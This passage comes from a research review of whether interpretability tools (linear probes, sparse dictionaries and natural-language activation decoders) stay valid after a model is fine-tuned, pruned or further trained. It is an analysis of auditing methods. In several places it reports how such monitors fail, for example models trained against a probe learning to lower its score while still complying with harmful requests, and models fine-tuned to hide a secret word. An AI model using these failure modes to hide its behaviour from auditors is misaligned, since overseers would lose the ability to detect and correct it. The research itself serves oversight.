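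This is hard to reconcile with Duan's observation that safety training leaves the refusal probe comparatively stable. Both studies used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, XSTest and fine-tuning on refusals, so Duan's ranking of properties may depend on details of the training data. The amount of training is also a poor predictor of how much probes degrade, since a few hundred examples degraded these probes more than DeepSeek's 800,000 degraded Tsatsos's.

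Where the probe reads the text may matter more. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt. This token comes immediately before the model's reply, so its activation is likely to reflect what the model is about to write, which fine-tuning changes most directly. An average over several tokens of the user's text depends less on the coming reply. Duan found a little evidence for this in a check on 12 cases, where AUC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

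Shire and Kim, who averaged activations over the prompt, got results much closer to Tsatsos's. Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUC drops by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. Shire and Kim applied these criteria to 18 comparisons between publicly released models, and none met either one. Nine of the comparisons used chat-formatted prompts for at least the updated model, so the use of raw text probably doesn't explain why the probes still worked.

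Layer choice is a less likely explanation. Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, used layers that had worked well on the original model, while Duan's totals include all six layers. But when Shire and Kim checked every second layer for their first set of updates, only 2 of 156 comparisons met Duan's criteria. Tsatsos checked every layer with a simpler classifier and found a loss of at most 0.030.

The studies also summarise their results differently. Duan counts individual cases where the drop exceeds a threshold, while Tsatsos averages over eight groups of prompts, which can hide a large drop in one group. In a check with one fixed layer per model, the AUC of the probe that was moved to the distilled Llama model fell by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and by 0.062 on prompts about privacy. Both would count as large drops under Duan's threshold.

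None of these studies varies the property, the token position and the training data separately, so how much each contributes is still unknown. A frozen probe can keep working after a major update or fail after a small one, so a team that relies on a probe has to test it on each updated model.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

The old threshold often stopped working, as it did in the two Mistral updates in the previous section, where AUC barely changed. In 11 of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at the old threshold at least doubled or fell by at least half.

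The effect depended on the stage of training. In OLMo 2, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, the false-positive rate rose by a factor of 5.9 from the base model to the first chat fine-tune, but by factors of only 1.05 and 1.06 over the next two stages. The format also changed from raw text to chat at the first stage, so the new weights may not explain the whole increase.

Tsatsos saw a similar problem with the probes' default threshold, the score at which a probe assigns both classes equal probability. The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A company using such a probe as a filter would have blocked more legitimate requests after the update.

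### Probes on a model that is still training

Models change throughout training as well as between releases. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes to a model partway through training, then continued training the model without updating the probes. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' performance had fallen to near chance for all three random seeds.

The information was still in the activations. From about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of old and new activations, Dingeto fitted an affine map

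h ≈ Ah′ + c

where A is a matrix and c a constant vector. Applying the map before the old probe restored its full performance.

Dingeto then restricted the map to find out what kind of change it had to undo. A rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, since it cannot reverse a change that stretches some directions or makes two directions overlap more. Restoring nearly all of the performance required a correction of rank 16 to 64 that changed lengths and angles. Corrections of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing, so the change was spread over more than a few directions. The models had at most 160 million parameters, and probes on a larger model may degrade at a different rate.

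Refitting does not always work this well. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe while a model learned to write code through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The remaining drop may have occurred because the model lost some of the information or because it stored the information in a way that a linear probe could not use as well.

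Dingeto has a clearer example of information becoming harder to read. Dingeto took a 160-million-parameter model that had been trained with an extra objective to keep certain words easy for a linear probe to detect, then dropped that objective and fine-tuned the model on ordinary text. Dingeto fitted new probes at each measurement. Their AUC for detecting the words was 0.98 to 0.99 at the start, but only 0.83 to 0.85 after 250 steps. An outdated probe can't explain this decline.

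Reinforcement learning can leave a probe's performance almost unchanged. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos applied frozen probes to models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. These models' activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether probes still work after a model changes.

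Training a model to lower a frozen probe's score can also make the probe out of date. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models learned to lower the score while still complying with harmful requests, and that a newly trained probe could still detect this.

### What a passing probe leaves untested

In most of these experiments, the label describes the prompt. "How can I kill a person?" is an unsafe request whichever model receives it, so an update doesn't change the correct label. The prompt's wording doesn't change either, so a probe that relies partly on wording can easily keep working.

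Tsatsos measured how well a prompt's wording alone predicts its class. A classifier that looked only at short sequences of characters reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, while the probes on the base models averaged about 0.90. XSTest is a hard dataset for a keyword detector because both classes contain alarming words by design. On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. Some of the information that the probes still detect after an update is therefore available from the prompt without examining the model.

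Predicting labels that depend on the model's own behaviour is a harder test for a probe. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on base models and used them to predict what the chat versions would answer when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. On many kinds of question, including those about countries, the base model's probe did about as well as one trained on the chat model. It did clearly worse on some questions about political figures and invented names. Probes trained on the chat model often did poorly on the same questions, so the update did not cause all of these failures.

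Even this experiment tests a property that the researchers picked in advance. A frozen refusal probe might keep an AUC of 0.93 on the "moon" model, but its score could not reveal the word game, just as the harmfulness score in the earlier example could not. Retraining the probe on the new model would give a better refusal score but still would not reveal the game.

A probe that fails after an update also reveals little about what changed. Across three fine-tunes that included both safety training and training on personal data, the AUC of Duan's personal-information probe fell by 0.13 to 0.15. The drop was about the same whether or not the fine-tune involved personal data, so an auditor could not have used it to tell what the developer had trained the model to do. An auditor could train a probe to check whether a model was hiding the word "moon", but only after suspecting that particular word.

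## Experiments with sparse dictionaries kept unchanged after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a sparse dictionary's output in many more ways than it can change a probe's, but most tests of reused dictionaries have mainly measured how well they reconstruct activations, which is easy to score on any model.

### The first tests on chat models

In 2024, researchers trained separate dictionaries on the base and chat versions of three models (Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the first version of Gemma 2B) and then swapped them. All the dictionaries read a middle layer and learned from the same collection of general text. On Mistral's chat model, the results were:

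| Measure | Base model's dictionary | Chat model's own dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered prediction loss | 98.85% | 99.01% |
| Loss with the reconstruction (1.70 without it) | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| Variance explained | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Mean squared error | 1,327 | 1,054 |
| Active latents per token | 126 | 101 |

The base dictionary recovered almost as much loss as one made for the chat model. However, it left 39.1% of the variance unexplained, about a quarter more than the chat dictionary's 30.8%, even though it used more latents per token.

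Recovered loss obscures this gap because it compares every dictionary with setting the activations to zero. Doing that halfway through the network erases everything the earlier layers computed and raises Mistral's loss from 1.70 to 10.37. The difference between adding 0.10 and adding 0.08 to the loss is tiny compared with that increase of 8.67. A reconstruction that added 0.5 would still score 94%, although it would raise the model's perplexity by 65%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

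The score also averages over ordinary text. If the "moon" model's new direction mattered only when a user asked about the secret, a dictionary could drop that direction and the score would hardly change.

On Qwen's chat model, the base model's dictionary recovered more of the loss than the chat model's own dictionary (97.64% compared with 95.75%) but explained less of the variance (59.2% compared with 76.1%).

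All these figures exclude fewer than 1% of tokens, mainly line breaks and the special token that starts each text, whose activation vectors are unusually long. With those tokens included, the base dictionary's mean squared error on Mistral's chat model rose from 1,327 to 724,350, but recovered loss fell only to 98.38%. The researchers fixed this by training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens from the chat model, which reduced its error to 1,189. Training a dictionary from scratch took 800 million tokens.

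Gemma was the exception. On its chat model, the base dictionary recovered only 25% of the loss and explained −1,499% of the variance, far worse than always guessing the average activation. The weights of Gemma's base and chat versions differed much more than such pairs usually do. Both scores can therefore detect a very large change.

How well a reused dictionary works also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. At five layers up to layer 23, dictionaries from the base model worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version as dictionaries trained for it. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the two sets of dictionaries had clearly different effects on the model's loss.

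### Old latents that respond to different text

When a dictionary reconstructs a chat model's activations less accurately than the base model's, the cause may be the different text that chat models usually process rather than fine-tuning. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Feature Drift*. They trained dictionaries on web text for six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths each. Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations on those conversations added another 2% to 3%, so most of the increase came from the change of text.

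Some activations changed even though the reconstructions were good. For 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the latents active in both models made up between 10% and 50% of those active in either. Each dictionary allowed 100 active latents per token, so the two models shared between about 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning makes existing latents respond in new contexts and the old dictionary can still describe the result.

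They looked for an example in how Gemma-2-2B's chat version refuses harmful requests. Using the base dictionary, they listed the 64 latents whose activity rose most on harmful prompts in the chat model, then did the same for the base model. Only 5 latents were on both lists. They then combined the directions of the latents on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, which was again a difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

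Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. With the base model's list, the share fell only to about 70%. Adding the chat-list approximation to harmless prompts made the model refuse about half of them, compared with less than 5% for the base-list approximation. A frozen dictionary can therefore contain latents that control a behaviour the base model lacked. Some of the difference between the lists may come from formatting, since the two models were given the requests in different templates and the researchers took activations from different final tokens.

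Fine-tuning may have created something new that these results could not show. The researchers described both models with the base model's dictionary, which contains only old latents, so they could find only old latents. Even the best 64 approximated the true refusal direction with a cosine of 0.51, which leaves out 74% of its squared length. The missing part could be a new direction, old content that the dictionary never learned, or old content that lay outside the top 64 latents.

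Training a separate dictionary on each model tends to give the opposite impression, that much has changed. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, did this for a one-layer model trained on English and Python. They fine-tuned it either on children's stories or on Lua, another programming language. They counted a latent as persisting if its activity correlated above 0.8 with that of a latent in the new dictionary. Of about 16,000 latents in the base model's dictionary, only 959 persisted in either fine-tune. A latent for Python's error-handling code disappeared after training on Lua, which is plausible because Lua has no such syntax.

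Two dictionaries trained on the same model can differ greatly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries on the same model from different random starting points and ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five of the ten models they studied, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no close match in another run. An auditor who trained separate dictionaries before and after fine-tuning and compared their most important latents could therefore conclude that nearly all of them were new, even if the model had not changed. Crosscoders avoid this matching problem by training one dictionary on both models.

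### Pruned models and a misleading score

Pruning compresses a model by setting many of its weights to zero. It adds no new knowledge but can damage the model badly, so it is a useful test of whether reconstruction scores reflect serious changes.

The first results were encouraging. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They used Wanda, which keeps weights that are large and receive strong inputs. Dictionaries from the original models did only slightly worse on the pruned models than new dictionaries did. At two of the three places they tested in GPT-2, reconstruction loss also rose only slightly when they deleted up to 90% of the weights in the dictionary itself.

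Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, also measured how well the pruned models still predicted text:

| Model and pruning | Perplexity | Unexplained variance, old dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, unpruned | 64 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 3 1B, smallest 30% of weights removed | 333 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 50% removed with Wanda | 34,020 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 2 2B, unpruned | 410 | 0.267 |
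| Gemma 2 2B, 50% removed with Wanda | 904 | 0.373 |

Wanda pruning at 50% left Gemma 3 1B unusable as a language model, but the old dictionary still explained 97.6% of the variance in its activations. The dictionary explained exactly the same share in a version whose perplexity was a hundred times lower. On Gemma 2 2B, where pruning did far less damage, the unexplained variance rose much more. Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their old dictionaries. The Gemma 3 result supports this only if the dictionary is used just to reconstruct activations, because the explained variance stayed high even though the model had stopped working.

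One reason may be that a single direction often dominates the score. Delisle and Tan found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied lay along one direction, because a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

total unexplained variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained variance in all other directions

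Their dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If an update doubled the missed share to 66%, the overall score would fall only to 99.93%. The researchers recommend removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. An auditor who already has a dictionary can instead leave that direction out when calculating variance explained.

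In Gemma Scope 2, Google's set of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, the share of variance left unexplained was about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction as it was overall. This distortion is much smaller than in Qwen, so it probably explains only part of the result for the pruned Gemma 3 model.

### What a change in the latents means

Latents can change far more than the activations they describe, as the results from Chopra in the section on theory showed. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B's chat version on four tasks. The table compares each copy with the original at layer 22, using the largest dictionary:

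| Fine-tuning data | Training examples | Cosine of activations | Cosine of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The latents changed less at earlier layers. For the MultiNLI model, their cosine was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.830 at layer 13. It fell steadily at layer 22 as training continued, from 0.740 after 400 examples to 0.557 after 2,000.

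The latent activations of a frozen dictionary clearly change after these fine-tunes, but it is less clear how much of the change is specific to what the models learned. Because these dictionaries use thresholds, a small shift in a model's activations can switch a latent on or off. Suppose 50 latents are active with equal strength, and such a shift replaces 22 of them with 22 others. The cosine similarity between the old and new latent strengths is then 28/50, or 0.56, about what Chopra measured for MultiNLI.

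A random change to the activation could produce some of this effect. A change of length 29 to an activation of length 100 would match the cosine of 0.960. Because the activation has 1,152 entries, such a change would typically shift a latent's input by 29/√1152, or about 0.85, assuming the encoder's directions have length 1. But with 262,144 latents, about 350 inputs would rise by more than 2.6, and about as many would fall by more than 2.6. Only latents near their thresholds would switch on or off, but a few dozen switches are enough to make the set of active latents look very different.

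Experiments with noise during training give some indirect support. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added random noise to the inputs of latents with learned thresholds. At the two highest noise levels, the average number of active latents fell to 122 and 203, below the target of 256, because the noise pushed inputs below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds.

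Chopra's table contains some evidence that the direction of a shift in activations matters as well as its size. The tool-calling fine-tune moved the activations slightly further than the refusal fine-tune did, but it changed the latents much less. If only size mattered, it would have changed them more. The comparison is weak because Chopra measured each model on text from its own task, with only 13 test examples for tool calling.

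Chopra also looked for the latents that the fine-tunes affected. Chopra extracted the main directions in which a fine-tune moved the activations, pushed the original activations along each one, and counted how many latents switched on or off. A language model then sorted the labels of the most affected latents into categories such as reasoning, code and safety. Each push was as large as the typical movement along that direction, so a direction could stand out only because the fine-tune moved activations further along it. Chopra compared these directions with one another, but a comparison with random pushes of the same length would show which switches are specific to the fine-tune.

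Such a control would also help to interpret another of Chopra's findings. All the fine-tunes disrupted some latents whose labels were unrelated to the task, such as ones for obscure trivia. Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning is less precise than it looks, but we would expect the same result if any change of that size turns latents near their thresholds on or off. An auditor who saw the "passwords" and "riddles" latents become more active in the "moon" model would need to know how often latents with unrelated labels change before drawing any conclusion.

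### Giving a dictionary only the difference

A more direct approach is to subtract the base model's activation first and give the dictionary only the difference, d. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained four LoRA fine-tunes of Gemma-2-9B on general instructions, with ranks from 4 to 32, and collected activation differences at six layers. This gave 24 combinations of rank and layer. For each one, Prasanth K measured the relative error

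‖d − d̂‖ / ‖d‖

where d̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the difference. An output of all zeros would give an error of exactly 1. Dictionaries trained on the base model's activations scored between 1.13 and 2.46, so they did worse than an output of zeros in every case. New dictionaries trained on the differences scored between 0.34 and 0.65 on held-out text. Prasanth K concludes that tools trained on a base model may be systematically blind to what a LoRA fine-tune adds.

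The experiment does not establish this, because the difference between two models' activations is a very unusual input for a dictionary trained on whole activations. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 8, and its input is 20 in the base model and 23 in the fine-tuned model. If the auditor runs the dictionary on each model separately, the latent's strength rises by 3. If the auditor supplies only the difference, the latent's input is 3, which is below the threshold, so its strength is zero and the test misses a change that the dictionary registers in normal use.

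The encoder and decoder also contain constants, so a dictionary produces some output even when its input is close to zero. Suppose that this output is always the same vector c, perpendicular to the difference. The relative error would then be √(1 + ‖c‖²/‖d‖²), and one can work backwards from the published errors to the length of c:

| Layer | Rank | Average length of d | Relative error | Implied length of c |
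|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 18.1 | 2.457 | 40.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 20.1 | 2.262 | 40.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 19.3 | 2.376 | 41.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 22.3 | 2.150 | 42.3 |
| 22 | 4 | 80.7 | 1.178 | 50.2 |
| 22 | 8 | 84.4 | 1.159 | 49.4 |
| 22 | 16 | 86.8 | 1.150 | 49.3 |
| 22 | 32 | 93.5 | 1.134 | 50.0 |

The implied length is almost the same for all four fine-tunes at each of these layers, as it would be if the dictionary returned roughly the same output whatever the fine-tune had changed. Its relative error would then be lower at layer 22 because the differences there are longer. This explanation does not fit the two deepest layers, where the implied length ranges from 144 to 214 at layer 32 and from 174 to 230 at layer 38.

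Prasanth K's second argument is that the new dictionaries learned directions unlike any in the old ones. The study matches each new latent to the old latent with the most similar direction, and the median cosine of these best matches is about 0.066. Prasanth K compares the results with an expected value of about 0 for random vectors, but that is the average for a single random pair, whereas each best match is selected from 16,384 old latents. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine of a random pair has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or 0.0167. The largest of 16,384 such cosines is typically 3.9 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.066, the same as the observed median.

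More than half of the new latents may therefore be no different from random vectors. The most likely explanation is that many of them were never trained. A dictionary's latents usually start out pointing in random directions, and a latent that is never active receives no updates under the training loss used here. The new dictionaries were trained on only about a million activation differences. The angles between the main subspaces of the old and new dictionaries were also close to chance. They averaged 74 degrees, while random subspaces of the same size would average about 77.

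Training dictionaries from a shared random start can mislead in the opposite way. Borobia and colleagues trained new dictionaries on original and pruned models and found that rarely active latents survived pruning best. After they removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match in the pruned model's dictionary, against 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. They conclude that pruning spares specialised features. But the two dictionaries appear to have started from the same random directions, and rarely active latents get the least training to move them away, so their matches may partly reflect the shared start. Dictionaries with different starting points matched on only 1% to 4% of latents, even when trained on the same model.

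Prasanth K acknowledges that the study needs a comparison between two dictionaries trained on the base model alone. The LoRA fine-tunes also gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts, so the experiment cannot connect any new direction to a change in behaviour.

The new dictionaries' low errors on held-out text are more informative, since they show that the differences contain structure a dictionary can learn. Some of that structure may be very simple. Unlike variance explained, relative error gives credit for reproducing the average difference, which takes only a constant vector. Other researchers use dictionaries trained on differences to look for planted traits, as in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026).

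### A fairer test

To find out what a frozen dictionary misses, an auditor can run it on both models as usual and compare the change in its reconstructions with the change in the activations. If ĥ and ĥ′ are the reconstructions of the base and fine-tuned activations, the share of the change that the dictionary captures is

1 − ‖d − (ĥ′ − ĥ)‖² / ‖d‖²

A score of 1 means that the reconstruction changed exactly as the activation did, and a score of 0 means that it matched the change no better than a reconstruction that stayed the same. The encoder receives only whole activations, like those it was trained on, and subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels any constant output.

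Writing e and e′ for the reconstruction errors on the two models makes the result easier to interpret, because

d − (ĥ′ − ĥ) = e′ − e

The part of the change that the dictionary misses equals the change in its reconstruction error. If the dictionary fails to represent some old content in the same way before and after fine-tuning, that error cancels out. Ordinary reconstruction scores measure the size of the error after fine-tuning, e′, so they cannot show how much of the change the dictionary missed.

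A sparse dictionary can miss most of a change even when its reconstruction errors before and after fine-tuning are almost identical. Suppose an activation has length 100, fine-tuning moves it by a distance of 10, and the reconstruction errors before and after, e and e′, both have length 45. If the cosine similarity between the errors is 0.98, then ‖e′ − e‖² is 2 × 45² × 0.02, or 81. The squared length of the change is 100, so the dictionary captures only 19% of that.

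None of the results above is this number, but Galichin and colleagues came closest. On the tokens where the base and chat activations differed most, they divided the squared reconstruction error on the chat model by the squared difference between the two models' activations (‖e′‖²/‖d‖²). The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the chat model's activation was closer to its reconstruction than to the base model's activation. They take this as evidence that the old dictionary captures patterns specific to the chat model.

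The ratio does not show how much of the change the dictionary captured, because that depends on how similar the two models' errors, e and e′, are. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 and the errors are equally large. If they are nearly identical, they cancel and the dictionary has captured almost all of the change. If they are unrelated, their squared lengths add up to the full squared length of the change, and the captured share is zero.

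Choosing tokens with a cosine below 0.9 also makes the ratio look better than it would for a subtle fine-tune. When two activations have equal length, their squared difference is 20% of their squared length at a cosine of 0.9 and 1% at a cosine of 0.995. A dictionary whose squared error is 10% of the squared length would therefore have a ratio of 0.5 at a cosine of 0.9 and 10 at 0.995.

The fairer test would need the same control as for Chopra's latents, replacing d with random vectors of the same length. If the dictionary captured 19% of the fine-tune's change and 18% of a random one, it would be barely better at representing what the model learned than at representing a random change. Averaging over many prompts before comparing would also help, because latents that switch on and off near their thresholds add noise to each reconstruction. Even if the dictionary scored well, its old labels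 might not describe the change.

### When better reconstruction went with worse detection

A dictionary can also reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations very well and still be less useful for the task. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) wanted to build a detector of AI-written text whose decisions could be explained. They trained simple classifiers on the latents of three sets of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, each set covering four layers. The first set was Google's released dictionaries, unchanged. For the second, they trained those dictionaries further on text from the detection dataset, still using the base model's activations. For the third, they fine-tuned the model to detect AI text and then trained the dictionaries on its activations.

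| Classifier | Unexplained variance | AUC, familiar kinds of text | AUC, unfamiliar kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, released dictionaries | not reported | 0.971 | 0.942 |
| Base model, further-trained dictionaries | 11% to 15% | 0.978 | 0.959 |
| Fine-tuned model, dictionaries trained on it | 3% to 5% | 0.995 | 0.831 |
| Fine-tuned model without dictionaries | does not apply | 0.998 | 0.856 |

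The dictionaries for the fine-tuned model had about a third of the reconstruction error and needed fewer latents, about 7 per token at layer 22 compared with 74. They also gave the best classifier of the three on familiar text but the worst on unfamiliar text.

The fine-tuned model did almost as badly on unfamiliar text without the dictionaries, so the weakness is probably in the model, and the dictionaries seem to have reproduced it faithfully. The experiment does not test frozen transfer, because the researchers did not apply the released dictionaries unchanged to the fine-tuned model. It does show that an auditor cannot use variance explained to choose between dictionaries when the underlying models differ. Fine-tuning for a single yes-or-no task may have made the model's activations easier to reconstruct.

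Borobia and colleagues found the same pattern in models that pruning had ruined. After Wanda removed 60% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, the model's perplexity was 110,751, yet a new dictionary trained on it left less variance unexplained than one trained on the original model (0.241 versus 0.367).

A dictionary can reconstruct well using the wrong directions, even on a single source of data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four common types of dictionary on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features in the simplest setting but only 43% in a harder one. If a dictionary's latents do not match the features of the model it was trained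 on, their labels are a poor guide to what changed in the next version.

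## Experiments with decoders that put activations into words

Activation decoders can write any sentence, but their training on the original model never rewarded them for describing a later change. Researchers have tested unchanged decoders on fine-tuned models by scoring how well the activations can be reconstructed from the descriptions, and by searching the descriptions for a planted word.

### How well NLAs reconstruct fine-tuned models

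Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied each of the four publicly released NLAs, unchanged, to twenty Taboo fine-tunes of its model. They used ten neutral sentences, such as one about a train leaving a platform, and ten trait-related prompts that try to extract the secret word. The table compares each model's fine-tunes with the original.

| Model | Change in variance explained, trait-related prompts | Change, neutral prompts | Median activation shift, trait-related prompts | Median shift, neutral prompts |
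|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.101 | +0.091 | 0.300 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.019 | +0.045 | 0.263 | 0.097 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.045 | +0.048 | 0.516 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.309 | −0.075 | 0.720 | 0.177 |

The activation shift was about 3 to 5 times as large on trait-related prompts as on neutral ones, so an auditor who tests a reused NLA only on ordinary text will underestimate how far the model has shifted. Only the Llama NLA became clearly worse. The Llama fine-tunes shifted most, and the NLA also lost more variance explained per unit of shift, about 0.28 compared with at most 0.10 for the other NLAs. But it started with the highest score, so even its worst results were about as good as the Qwen NLA's on the original Qwen model.

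The researchers also tried five other relatives of Qwen2.5-7B. Reconstruction did not change significantly on a fine-tune with a more conversational tone. It also did not change significantly on three fine-tunes trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, although such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. On Qwen2.5-Coder, reconstruction became so poor that the NLA was unusable.

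Qwen2.5-Coder and the ordinary chat model the NLA was made for both come from the Qwen2.5 base model, but Qwen2.5-Coder is not a fine-tune of that chat model. Alibaba trained the base model on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of code-heavy text and then made a new chat model from the result. The collapse therefore shows a limit on reusing an NLA between models that share a base, and is weaker evidence about how much a model can be fine-tuned before its NLA stops working.

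### Why a good score can hide the change

Suppose an NLA ignored the fine-tuning completely and wrote the description that suited the original activation h. Let r be the vector that the reconstructor builds from that description, and d the activation difference. The squared error on the fine-tuned model is then

‖h + d − r‖² = ‖h − r‖² + ‖d‖² + 2 d·(h − r)

If d is unrelated to the old error, h − r, the last term averages to zero and variance explained falls by the activation shift. For the Qwen Taboo models on neutral prompts, it would fall by only about 0.09, so a description could omit everything the fine-tuning changed and still get a decent score.

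In all eight comparisons, the real scores were better than those expected from an NLA that ignored the change. On Llama's trait-related prompts, for example, variance explained fell by 0.309 rather than about 0.72. The comparison is rough because the shifts are medians and the score changes are means. The descriptions may therefore have captured part of the change, but not necessarily the secret. All twenty Taboo models play the same game, so a description that mentioned a word puzzle could recover what they have in common.

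The Qwen scores rose, so they need another explanation. They rose by a similar amount for all twenty words, between 0.08 and 0.12, and on both kinds of prompt, so the NLA's success or failure at naming the word is very unlikely to be the cause. One possible explanation is that the fine-tuned models' activations vary less. Suppose the original activations have a variance of 10 and the NLA's error is 3, which gives a score of 0.70. If fine-tuning reduces the variance to 7 and the error to 2, the score rises to 0.80, because the researchers always divide the error by the original model's variance. Dividing by the fine-tuned model's own variance would give 0.71.

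Even for an unmodified model, a description can be good enough to reconstruct the activation but too vague or inaccurate to inform a reader. Denamganaï tested this with the NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a generator wrote a short true account and several false ones that changed one or two claims. A language model judge then tried to pick out the true account using only the NLA's description. On a scale from 0% for shuffled descriptions to 100% for a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, but 92% to 100% when it could read the conversation itself. Methods that used the descriptions to tell different conversations apart scored 58% to 74% for Qwen. The descriptions conveyed the subject of a conversation but lost most of its details, so they may miss the effect of a small fine-tune that changes only a detail.

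Training an NLA for longer does not reliably fix this. When Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but after an early peak the descriptions became worse at revealing the mathematical technique behind an answer and the historical period of a book excerpt. They suggest that the descriptions lose information that helps little with reconstruction and gain information that helps more. Recovery of Taboo words, however, improved for most of the training.

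### Unchanged NLAs can name the secret word

Torrielli and colleagues applied the same four NLAs to Taboo models hiding "moon", "ship" and "snow", generated a description at every token of 384 conversations, and counted the descriptions that contained the secret word. The share was 19.8% for Qwen, 25.8% and 26.8% for the two Gemma models, and 14.3% for Llama. The conversations averaged between 55 and 89 tokens, so a typical one produced 13 to 15 descriptions containing the word.

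Reused decoders can therefore detect some of what fine-tuning adds. Their reconstruction quality does not reliably predict how often they name the word. Llama came last on both measures, but Qwen, the only model whose reconstruction improved on trait-related prompts, had a lower recovery rate than either Gemma model.

Counting a known word is easier than finding an unknown one, and the descriptions can mislead an auditor about where the word comes from. At one token of a prompt that asked for the secret, the Gemma 3 12B NLA described educational content "listing word associations for 'ship'", but the prompt contained no such list. An auditor who took the description literally would conclude that the user's text was about ships. To attribute the word to the fine-tuning, the auditor would have to notice that it was missing from the prompt and kept recurring in the descriptions.

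The layer that the activations come from also matters. On six of the Taboo models that Bazzani and Mossing used, an NLA trained on layer 24 named the secret word more reliably when they gave it activations from an earlier layer. If an NLA doesn't name the word at the layer it was trained on, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has no secret.

### Do decoders only restate the text?

Text inversion would make a decoder useless for finding what changed between a model and its fine-tune. If both models process the same sentence, a decoder that only restates the sentence gives the same description of their activations.

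A description can also get most of the reconstruction score by restating the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. An NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens explained about 0.8. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. The researchers did not see this copying cause much harm in their auditing tests.

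Secret words test the objection well because researchers can change the word while keeping the text constant. Torrielli and colleagues looked separately at the chat template and user message, which are identical for the three Taboo fine-tunes of each model. At these tokens, the descriptions contained the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's secret word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain why the same text led to three different words. The rates at these tokens are close to those for whole conversations, so hints in the models' replies did not produce most of the successes.

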